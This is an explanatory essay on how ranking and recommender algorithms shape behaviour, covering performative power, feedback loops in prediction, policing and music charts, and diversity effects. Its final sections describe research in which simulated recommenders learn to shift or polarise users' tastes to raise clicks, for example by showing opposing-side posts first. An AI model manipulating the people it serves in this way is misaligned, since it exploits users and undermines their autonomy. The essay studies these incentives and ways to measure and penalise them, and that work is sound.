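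Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. They point out that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms rank the candidates. If three people compete for two jobs, one goes without, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate rejected by the first firm may also be hired by the second, because the runner-up at one may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They also dismiss much of the concern about screening, because a recruiter's attention is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

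This is a good answer to the claim that a shared model must leave more people unemployed. It is less convincing for loans, because lenders do not have a fixed number to give out. If a shared model wrongly rejects a thousand reliable borrowers, those loans may not go to anyone else. Even when the number of people who go without stays the same, a shared ranking can affect who they are, and someone ranked last this year may be ranked last again next year.

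Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different models can pool more evidence than one, and together they are more likely to give an unfamiliar kind of candidate a chance. A vendor could combine many models into one and do at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

### Performative power

Counting votes or rejections requires a researcher to know in advance which outcome to look at. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a more general measure of how much a firm could change the people who use its system. They had competition law in mind, where regulators struggle to say what market a free online service belongs to. Their definition is

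P = max over f in F of (1 ÷ |U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum Σ runs over everyone in U. The symbols are:

- U is the population, |U| is the number of people in it, and u is one of them.
- z(u) is the data that describe person u as things stand, such as minutes spent on a certain kind of video.
- F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and f is one of them.
- z_f(u) is what the same data would be if the firm made change f.
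- dist is a measure of how far apart two sets of data are. For minutes of viewing, it can be the difference, ignoring the sign.
- E is the expected value, since the same change could turn out differently by chance.

So the investigator works out the average change per person for each possible change to the algorithm, then takes the largest. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which covers cases where the firm can get as close as it likes to a maximum without reaching it.)

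Suppose a video site has four viewers and could make two changes. The table shows how many minutes of political video each viewer would watch in a day.

| Viewer | Now | After change 1 | After change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Dev | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Average distance from now | – | 2.5 | 6 |

The site's performative power is 6 minutes. Change 1 raises total viewing from 60 minutes to 70, while change 2 leaves it at 60 because the gains and losses cancel. Opposite changes cancel in a vote tally but not in performative power, where a change in either direction counts as influence.

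Performative power is also an average, so a site with a thousand users can have the same score as one with a billion. To account for reach, an investigator can multiply the score by the number of people in U, or define U as everyone in a country, so that people the site does not affect lower the average.

The definition compares only people's data with and without a change by the firm. Hardt and colleagues stress that an investigator need not know what the firm is trying to maximise, or whether it succeeds. The system's level of autonomy is irrelevant for the same reason. If a change to a credit model alters who gets a loan, the measured effect is the same whether an officer signs each refusal or the software issues it. An investigator does need a credible estimate of what would have happened without the change, which usually requires an experiment or a chance event that resembles one.

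The maximum is at least as large as the effect of any one change, so a single good experiment gives a lower bound, and researchers don't have to test every possible change. Hardt and colleagues took such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. That is about one extra click in 208 showings, but 21 per cent more than the advert got in second place. Over a billion showings, the move would redirect 4.8 million clicks.

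### What happened when search results moved

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the measure to Google Search. Their example was the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had pushed rival services down the results and put its own in eye-catching boxes. The case depended partly on how much traffic such changes can redirect.

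The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that altered the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before it appeared on the screen. For each search, the extension picked at random between the normal page and six altered versions. Some swapped two results, and others hid adverts or shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable.

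On the normal page, the top result got 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its traffic. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half. In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, since Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when placed there.

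Adverts and boxes made the loss larger. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks from the combined effect of adverts, boxes and a one-place drop. That figure comes from only about 3 per cent of the data, and the volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not search as the public does. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but that result comes from only about 600 searches.

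Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply again to turn clicks into a measure of power over another business. In their example, 80 per cent of the visitors whom other sites send to a price-comparison site come from Google, and 70 per cent of those come when the site is in one of the top two places. If Google could divert 53 per cent of this last group, a little below the 66 per cent for the top result, it could redirect 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the visitors sent by other sites. The 80 per cent is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70 per cent is an assumption, and changing it would change the answer in proportion.

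A search engine is at level 1, "tool", on Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, and the volunteers chose every link they clicked.

### When the multiplication misleads

Some effects cancel out. Facebook's turnout message didn't favour a party, so most of the 340,000 extra votes would have offset each other. If they had split 52 to 48, the national gap would have moved by 13,600 votes. Florida, with about 6 per cent of the population, would have accounted for around 800 of those, which is still more than the 537 votes that decided the state in 2000.

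An average can also hide effects that do not cancel out for the people affected. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black candidates and 58.3 per cent of those from white candidates. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about 11 per cent of them showed a significant disadvantage for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black candidates' applications.

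People also influence each other, which makes it harder to estimate a total from effects on individuals. The lower bound from search adverts assumes that what one person sees has no effect on anyone else's clicks. This is reasonable for adverts, but much less so for social networks. In the 2010 turnout experiment, influence between friends accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated total. In a job market, the effect on others is negative, since a system that improves one applicant's chances reduces someone else's.

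Effects fade at different speeds. A vote on election day is final, but a change of opinion in June matters in November only if it lasts. If half of it disappears each month, only 3 per cent remains after five months. A feed can renew the effect, but the total may still level off. If the feed adds 0.2 points a month and half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the total stops growing at 0.4 points. It could climb further if the system retrained on behaviour it had helped to cause.

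Users may also notice changes and adapt. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues changed each search separately and kept the changes small, so they measured how people behave before learning to distrust the top result. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation stopped after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse. A search engine that put poor results first every day might lose its users and therefore its influence over them.

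Competition limits influence in a similar way. Hardt and colleagues analysed a simplified market in which two firms offer the same service and users always choose the one that treats them better. At equilibrium, neither firm has any performative power. Real users don't switch so freely, especially when their friends are all on one network. The model also assumes that the firms compete. If they coordinated, they could together have as much power as a monopoly.

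Even a large and lasting total may not matter. If a redesign takes one second a day from each of a billion people, they lose almost 32 years in total each day, but each person's loss is trivial. Nothing later combines those lost seconds, whereas an election combines votes, so a small difference in the total can decide the winner. Small effects are therefore most worrying where something depends on their sum, such as an election result or a company's survival, or where they keep falling on the same people.

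Performative power measures the most a firm could do with its algorithm, so a firm can have a great deal of it and use very little. It also does not show whether a change is harmful, because the same score could come from steering people towards scams or towards reliable medical advice. Hardt and colleagues describe it as potential for harm and say that a finding of actual harm needs further argument.

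## Feedback loops: when predictions change the data they learn from

Performative power measures the effect of a single change to an algorithm. But engineers keep retraining most ranking systems and many risk scores on behaviour that earlier versions helped shape. This feedback loop can make the original influence grow, level off or die away, depending on how people respond.

Economists worried about such loops long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found a partial answer in the 1950s. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history. Suppose a pollster's published forecast of a candidate's vote share sways some voters. The result can't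 fall below a forecast of 0 per cent or rise above a forecast of 100 per cent. So if a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, some forecast in that range must come true even after everyone has read it.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), brought this idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear and so many drivers take it that it fills with traffic. Pedreschi and colleagues give the example of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, three navigation apps sent so much traffic through it that residents could not get out of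 their driveways.

The theory needs five definitions, in which θ stands for a model's settings, the numbers that engineers fit to data:

- The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that people would produce with model θ in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that these data are the same for every model.
- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model does. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. If ε is 0, the model has no influence.
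- Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that it brings about.
- A stable model is the best available fit to the data that it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all.

A small example shows how these fit together. Suppose an app predicts how many political videos its users will watch each day, and fills their feeds accordingly. If it predicts 0, they watch 1 on average, and every video added to the prediction adds half a video to what they watch:

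average = 1 + 0.5 × last prediction

Each time engineers retrain the model, its new prediction is the latest average.

| Times retrained | Prediction | What users then watch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| Many | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The stable prediction is 2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

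ε < γ ÷ β

Here γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best settings, and β measures how strongly changes in the data can tilt that curve. For squared error both are 2, so ε must be below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. In the example ε is 0.5, which is why the gap halves.

If each predicted video added one video to what people watched, the prediction would rise by 1 at every retraining and never settle. If each one instead reduced viewing by half a video, as might happen with users tired of politics, the loop would correct itself, with predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching two-thirds.

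A feedback loop can fail to settle when people change their behavior abruptly as a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the predicted chance of a jam is at least one half, and takes it otherwise. If the model predicts 0, every driver takes the road and causes a jam. The retrained model then predicts 1, so every driver avoids the road, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

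The theorem helps explain how loops behave, but it guarantees little about real products. It requires neatly curved error functions, which the neural networks behind most feeds do not have. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, but someone who has used a feed for a year may respond differently than they did on the first day.

### Why an accuracy check misses the effect

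In the example, the final model predicts 2 and people watch 2. If it had predicted 0, they would have watched 1, so the prediction itself causes half of the viewing.

An accuracy check compares predictions with outcomes, and here they match. They would also match in an app whose users watched two political videos a day whatever it predicted, so engineers could not tell from the records that the first app had doubled its users' viewing. To tell the two apps apart, they would have to give some randomly chosen users a different prediction. In the first app, users who got a prediction of 0 would drop to one video a day.

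Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected after such a model is deployed never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the point more generally by showing how to build predictors that actively shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictors are useful.

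*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out a related gap in the original theory, which compares one model in use with another but not with the case where no model is in use. Without that baseline, the theory can define the effect of switching between versions but not the total effect of introducing a system.

### Learning and steering

The video app changes its users' behaviour without making its predictions more accurate. If viewing varies just as much around an average of 2 as around an average of 1, people are equally hard to predict at either level, so the stable model is also the optimal one.

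Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ using a biased coin, and the example works equally well with clicks. Suppose half of a site's users are fans of a certain kind of video. If the site predicts a 0.5 chance of a click for everyone, fans click with probability 0.7 and the others with 0.3. Moving a prediction away from 0.5 moves the real chance in the same direction, but only a fifth as far.

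| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for fans | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Fans' real chance of a click | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Prediction for other users | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Other users' real chance of a click | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The optimal model's probabilities are exaggerated and wrong for both groups. It still has the lower average error because it makes fans click more and other users click less, and behaviour closer to "always" or "never" is easier to predict.

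Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error in use = error on today's data + change in error as the data shift

A model can lower its prediction error by learning, which means fitting today's data better, or by steering, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. If the site switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the error on today's users rises from 0.188 to 0.194. Steering then lowers the error by 0.011, to 0.183, which more than offsets the increase.

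Ordinary retraining fits the model only to current data, so it would never choose the exaggerated model. A company could still end up with that model by trying several on live users and keeping the one with the lowest error after deployment. The company would gain less from this where influence is weak, since Perdomo and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low.

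### Patrols that follow recorded crime

A loop can also run while people's behaviour stays the same and only the records change, as in the predictive policing simulation mentioned earlier. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with one officer and two districts as an urn of red and black balls. Each day the software draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to district A if the ball is red or district B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour, so the mix of colours is its running estimate of where crime happens.

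Even if the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols between them is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

The feedback loop does more harm when crime rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 48 per cent of them to A. But Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. An accuracy check would again find nothing wrong, because officers in B find crime as often as the records predict, and no officers are in A to observe that its rate is almost as high.

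Crimes reported by residents can limit this loop, since people can call the police wherever the officer is. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives A about 46 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 48. The remaining error grows with the gap between districts. For the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, estimates of drug use imply that the busier one should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. It got all the patrols in simulations that used only patrol discoveries. With reports included, the formula gives it about 60 per cent.

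Ensign and colleagues also propose a way to remove the error. If the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes found there and 10 per cent of those found in B. This cancels out the extra crimes that officers find in a district only because they are there more often. The researchers tested the filter in 300 simulated years of PredPol, a commercial policing product. The predicted split between districts varied widely from run to run without the filter, but stayed near the correct value with it.

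The correction is easy to apply because it needs only a record of where patrols went. However, it assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. If people in one district are reluctant to call the police, their reports introduce a new bias. The study consists entirely of proofs and simulations, so it shows what such software could do, not what happened in any police force.

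### Rankings that follow downloads

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts observed a loop among real people in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) reports that more than 14,000 participants visited a website where they could download songs from a set of 48, all unfamiliar to them.

*Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) describes how the researchers divided the participants among separate "worlds". Sixteen worlds showed how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and eight of those also sorted the songs by that number. Two more worlds showed no counts. Sorting by past downloads is about the simplest ranking system possible and uses no machine learning, but it has the same loop as a modern feed. A song near the top gets more attention, and the resulting downloads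 help keep it there.

Songs that did well in one world often did much worse in another. A song's quality was only weakly related to its success, and stronger social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. Since the worlds offered the same songs to similar people, much of the difference must have come from chance early downloads that later visitors copied. A real music service has only one world, so its top song appears to have succeeded on merit.

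*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews several later experiments that complicate the earlier findings. Salganik and Watts gave songs false download counts at the start, which weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. Another team separated the effect of the counts from the effect of the list order, and found that the order did more to make success unpredictable. A third team found no effect of social influence, though an experimenter supervised its participants in a computer lab.

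Because list order matters, ranking songs by quality could be a remedy. In the mathematical model in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), this ranking makes the market predictable even if people can see and copy each other's choices. The market still produces blockbusters, but they are the better songs. However, somebody has to measure quality in a way that popularity has not already distorted. The Music Lab's worlds without download counts could supply such a measure, but few commercial sites keep anything like them.

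### Do recommenders narrow people's choices?

Pedreschi and colleagues call the continuing mutual influence between people and algorithms "human-AI coevolution". A common worry is that each round of recommendations narrows people's interests. They discuss a mathematical model by Ray Jiang and others in which a recommender that predicted tastes perfectly narrowed interests quickly. Adding randomness to users' choices and enlarging the pool of items each slowed the narrowing.

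A recommender can increase the diversity of what each person consumes while reducing diversity across the group, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose one listener plays only jazz, another only folk, a third only metal and a fourth only opera. If a recommender leads all four to divide their time between pop and rock, each listener goes from one genre to two, while the group goes from four to two.

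*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulated shopping based on the records of 2,191 Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose alone. The recommender retrained every month for two years. The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 if nearly all are of one item.

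Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 lowered the average individual Gini by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the recommender. Each customer's purchases therefore became more even on average, but for most recommenders, purchases across all customers became more concentrated. One recommender, LightGCN, more than doubled the similarity between customers' purchases, while another, NeuMF, cut it by up to a third.

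Four months later, the team changed its interpretation. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added listening records from the music service Last.fm and followed each simulation month by month, whereas the earlier paper had mostly compared end points. Customers with higher adoption rates still tended to end up with more diverse purchases. But at any given adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily over time, with every recommender and on both datasets. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by comparing only end points.

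That conclusion may go too far. The adoption rates tested include zero, at which nobody follows the recommender, so something else must cause at least part of the decline. The most likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of the options from a customer's own past purchases and another 40 per cent from the bestsellers. The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of individual diversity here, because it covers only items that a person has already bought. Someone who bought two things once each would score as perfectly diverse, ahead of someone who bought fifty things in uneven amounts.

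The findings on collective diversity are easier to attribute to the recommenders because they vary with adoption. On the Amazon data, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption of the SpectralCF recommender to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm the changes were mild, perhaps because listeners had far more artists to choose from. Concentration grew more slowly as the simulations went on, which suggests that it has a limit.

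There is less evidence from real customers, and it is mixed. The 2025 paper cites a field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar on a retail website, where recommendations based on other shoppers' purchases increased individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. It also cites studies of Spotify in which recommendations were associated with less varied listening by individuals.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

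*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides rare evidence of what happens after a feed learns from an unusual event. The evidence comes from a large experiment on one of China's biggest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the app's operator recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed.

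From 29 April to 6 May, the app raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users. Each user's boost stopped after one reminder appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18.5 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the control group.

The campaign backfired. During that week, the boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. The increase in total use shrank to about 1 per cent and disappeared after the sixth week following the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

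Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the feed changed in response. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9 per cent larger in the boosted group than in the control group. The share for celebrity entertainment was 0.6 per cent larger, and the share for current affairs was 1.3 per cent smaller. Categories popular with fans of celebrity content generally gained the most.

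The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because Luo and colleagues used changes in the feed to infer what the recommender had learned. The reminders might have worked as advertisements for celebrities or for the app itself. The campaign did not involve live streams, and viewing of them stayed the same, which is evidence against a general rise in enthusiasm for the app. But the changes in the feed look small compared with the effect on behaviour. For example, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03 per cent of recommendations to about 2.06 per cent during the campaign. The theory also predicts the strongest response among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates tend in that direction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

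Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign among users who saw a reminder only because of the boost. This is a surprisingly large effect for one video among the 400 or so that the app serves a typical user each day, and it needs replication. But the comparison understates the effect if the recommender also applied what it had learned to the control group.

### Ways out of a loop

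If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign accidentally broke a feedback loop. The feed rarely showed the videos that could have corrected its predictions, and a small intervention was enough to change that. Engineers do this deliberately through exploration, which means showing people items that the model does not rank highly. Exploration corrects mistakes about what people will watch, but that does not necessarily benefit them, and here it made an app more absorbing for people who should have been asleep.

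Exploration can also give some users a worse feed while engineers experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that need fewer trials. After releasing one model, engineers can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data, so they only have to learn how people would have behaved differently under it.

Fresh data from outside the loop help in a similar way to residents' crime reports. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result on generative models, which produce text or images. Retraining such a model partly on its own output still stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the new training data.

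None of these remedies measures how much influence a system already has. To measure that, a company would need to withhold its predictions from some users for long enough to see how they behave without them. Outsiders usually cannot do this, and Pedreschi and colleagues note that the data available to outsiders typically record what people chose but not what the system had recommended. They call for studies that track the recommendations, people's responses, and the subsequent retraining through every turn of the loop.

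## When a recommender gains by changing its users

A company that rewards a recommender for clicks usually wants it to learn people's tastes and cater to them. But clicks also go up if people's tastes change in ways that make them easier to please or predict. This is the steering described in the last section, with clicks in place of accuracy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarises his concern that a recommender learning from long-run results might choose items partly for their effect on the user's later interests and beliefs. Such a change, caused by what a system showed someone, is called a preference shift.

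### When a shift in tastes pays

Suppose item X gets an average of 0.5 clicks per user every week, while item Y gets 0.4 in the first week and 0.7 in each later week because people develop a taste for it.

| Weeks counted | Total clicks for item X | Total clicks for item Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A recommender that maximises one week's clicks shows item X, and one that maximises three weeks' clicks shows item Y. The number of weeks it counts is its horizon. If a shift costs c clicks in the first week and brings in g extra clicks in every later week, it pays over a horizon of H weeks when

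(H − 1) × g > c

Here c is 0.1 and g is 0.2, so two weeks are enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a person whose tastes can shift permanently from one set to another. If the average reward after the shift can be higher than the best available without it, any system that maximises total reward over a long enough horizon will cause the shift.

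A recommender can gain by changing its users' tastes without a plan or any concept of taste. Suppose a company has two feeds, one that always shows item X and one that always shows item Y. It runs an A/B test, giving each feed to a random group of users for three weeks, and keeps the feed that gets more clicks. The company will keep the feed with item Y, although neither feed predicts anything. It would have kept the one with item X if the test had lasted only one week.

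A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. If a clickbait item gets 0.6 clicks in the first week and, because people learn to distrust it, 0.3 in each later week, it beats item X over one week. Over three weeks it gets 1.2 clicks, and item X gets 1.5. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. So shortening the horizon prevents only the shifts that take time to increase clicks.

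### How selection can undo short-sightedness

An engineer who worries about preference shifts might try to prevent them by building a recommender that counts only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that is enough. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would tend to find that behaviour, and pursued if the learner does it. If the learner is short-sighted, an incentive can be present but hidden (not revealed).

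In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. They set the program to count only the current round, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune a model's settings automatically. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often switched to cooperating. A learner that had happened to cooperate in the previous round started the scored round in a better position, so the outer loop tended to copy it. The outer loop therefore rewarded the delayed benefit of cooperating, even though each learner was still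 short-sighted.

Even without an outer loop, short-sightedness was hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so its cooperation tended to fall in rounds that its own earlier cooperation had improved.

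They also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and how often people came back depended on how much they liked the top article. The recommender could therefore gain by changing people's interests or by changing who used the service. A real outlet that publishes inflammatory stories might likewise attract people with extreme views and lose moderates, without changing anyone's mind. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed about 60 per cent. Interests would have changed under any recommender in this model, so the finding is only that selection increased the change.

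As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed continually rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from changes it has made. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. In an ordinary A/B test, by contrast, each user normally stays with one version throughout, so that version is credited with any change in the user's tastes.

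### What simulated users revealed

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise total reward over a series of actions. They call it "user tampering" when such a recommender changes people's opinions to earn more reward later. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect opinions and would gain by doing so. The system exploits tampering if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions.

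Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning recommender that showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They modeled five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a post from either of the other sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own, as some studies of social media have found.

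The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists mostly got centrist posts, since the recommender had no way to polarise them.

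The arithmetic is the same as for items X and Y. The recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks by showing a right-wing post to a strongly left-wing user. If 15 left-wing posts are still to come, it gains clicks overall when the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.02.

But tampering earned the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picked posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also mean that a company could have avoided the harm here while giving up almost no reward.

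*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a different model of how tastes change, based on a theory from economics. Its simulated users drifted towards tastes that suited what they expected to see. The simulation also included two regions of taste where users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A long-horizon recommender drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them around a single taste. A one-step recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly.

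The table shows how well the items users chose matched their tastes at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items. The last column is for a long-horizon recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to do well on all three measures.

| Tastes used for scoring | One-step | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
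| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step version, but with items that users' earlier selves would not have valued. Training on all three scores fixed this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below that of the one-step version. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is 30 per cent, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. They seem more likely to accept a one-step recommender with the same extra scores, since it beat the ordinary one-step version on all three rows.

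The more practical part of the work is a way to forecast shifts in users' tastes before a company releases a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how tastes would develop under other recommenders. Its estimates were imprecise but ranked the recommenders correctly. With real people, the method would depend on an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, which nobody can check directly because tastes can't be observed.

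Both research teams designed simulations in which a recommender could gain by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and add that not every real setting will be like that. The simulations are good evidence that standard training methods can find such opportunities, but they don't show how common or large they are.

### Which shifts are bad?

Item Y could be a conspiracy channel or a cookery series. Any feed changes tastes somewhat, as do friends, teachers and books, and few people would want software that kept their tastes exactly as they were. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The second could discourage changes that come from good arguments.

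A penalty on preference shifts therefore needs a baseline set of tastes to compare against. The simplest option is the users' starting tastes, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would then keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

The random feed in the 2022 simulation stands in for how tastes would develop without a recommender, but it wasn't neutral. Users who saw random items drifted towards the region of taste opposite the one the trained recommenders pushed them towards. A random sample of a real catalogue would also favour whatever the catalogue contains most of. Even if the result is called "natural", it isn't necessarily what people would choose for themselves.

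In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found a serious fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every objection they had before they changed |
| The person at the start | Holds back later growth, and can still cause unwanted shifts |
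| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted shifts |
| The person at each moment, provided that the system does not alter how their tastes develop | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
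| Every version of the person that could come about | Often allows only inaction |

In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Going by Bob's starting tastes would protect him, but the same approach fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his starting wishes encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it. The system has changed his tastes by doing what he originally wanted.

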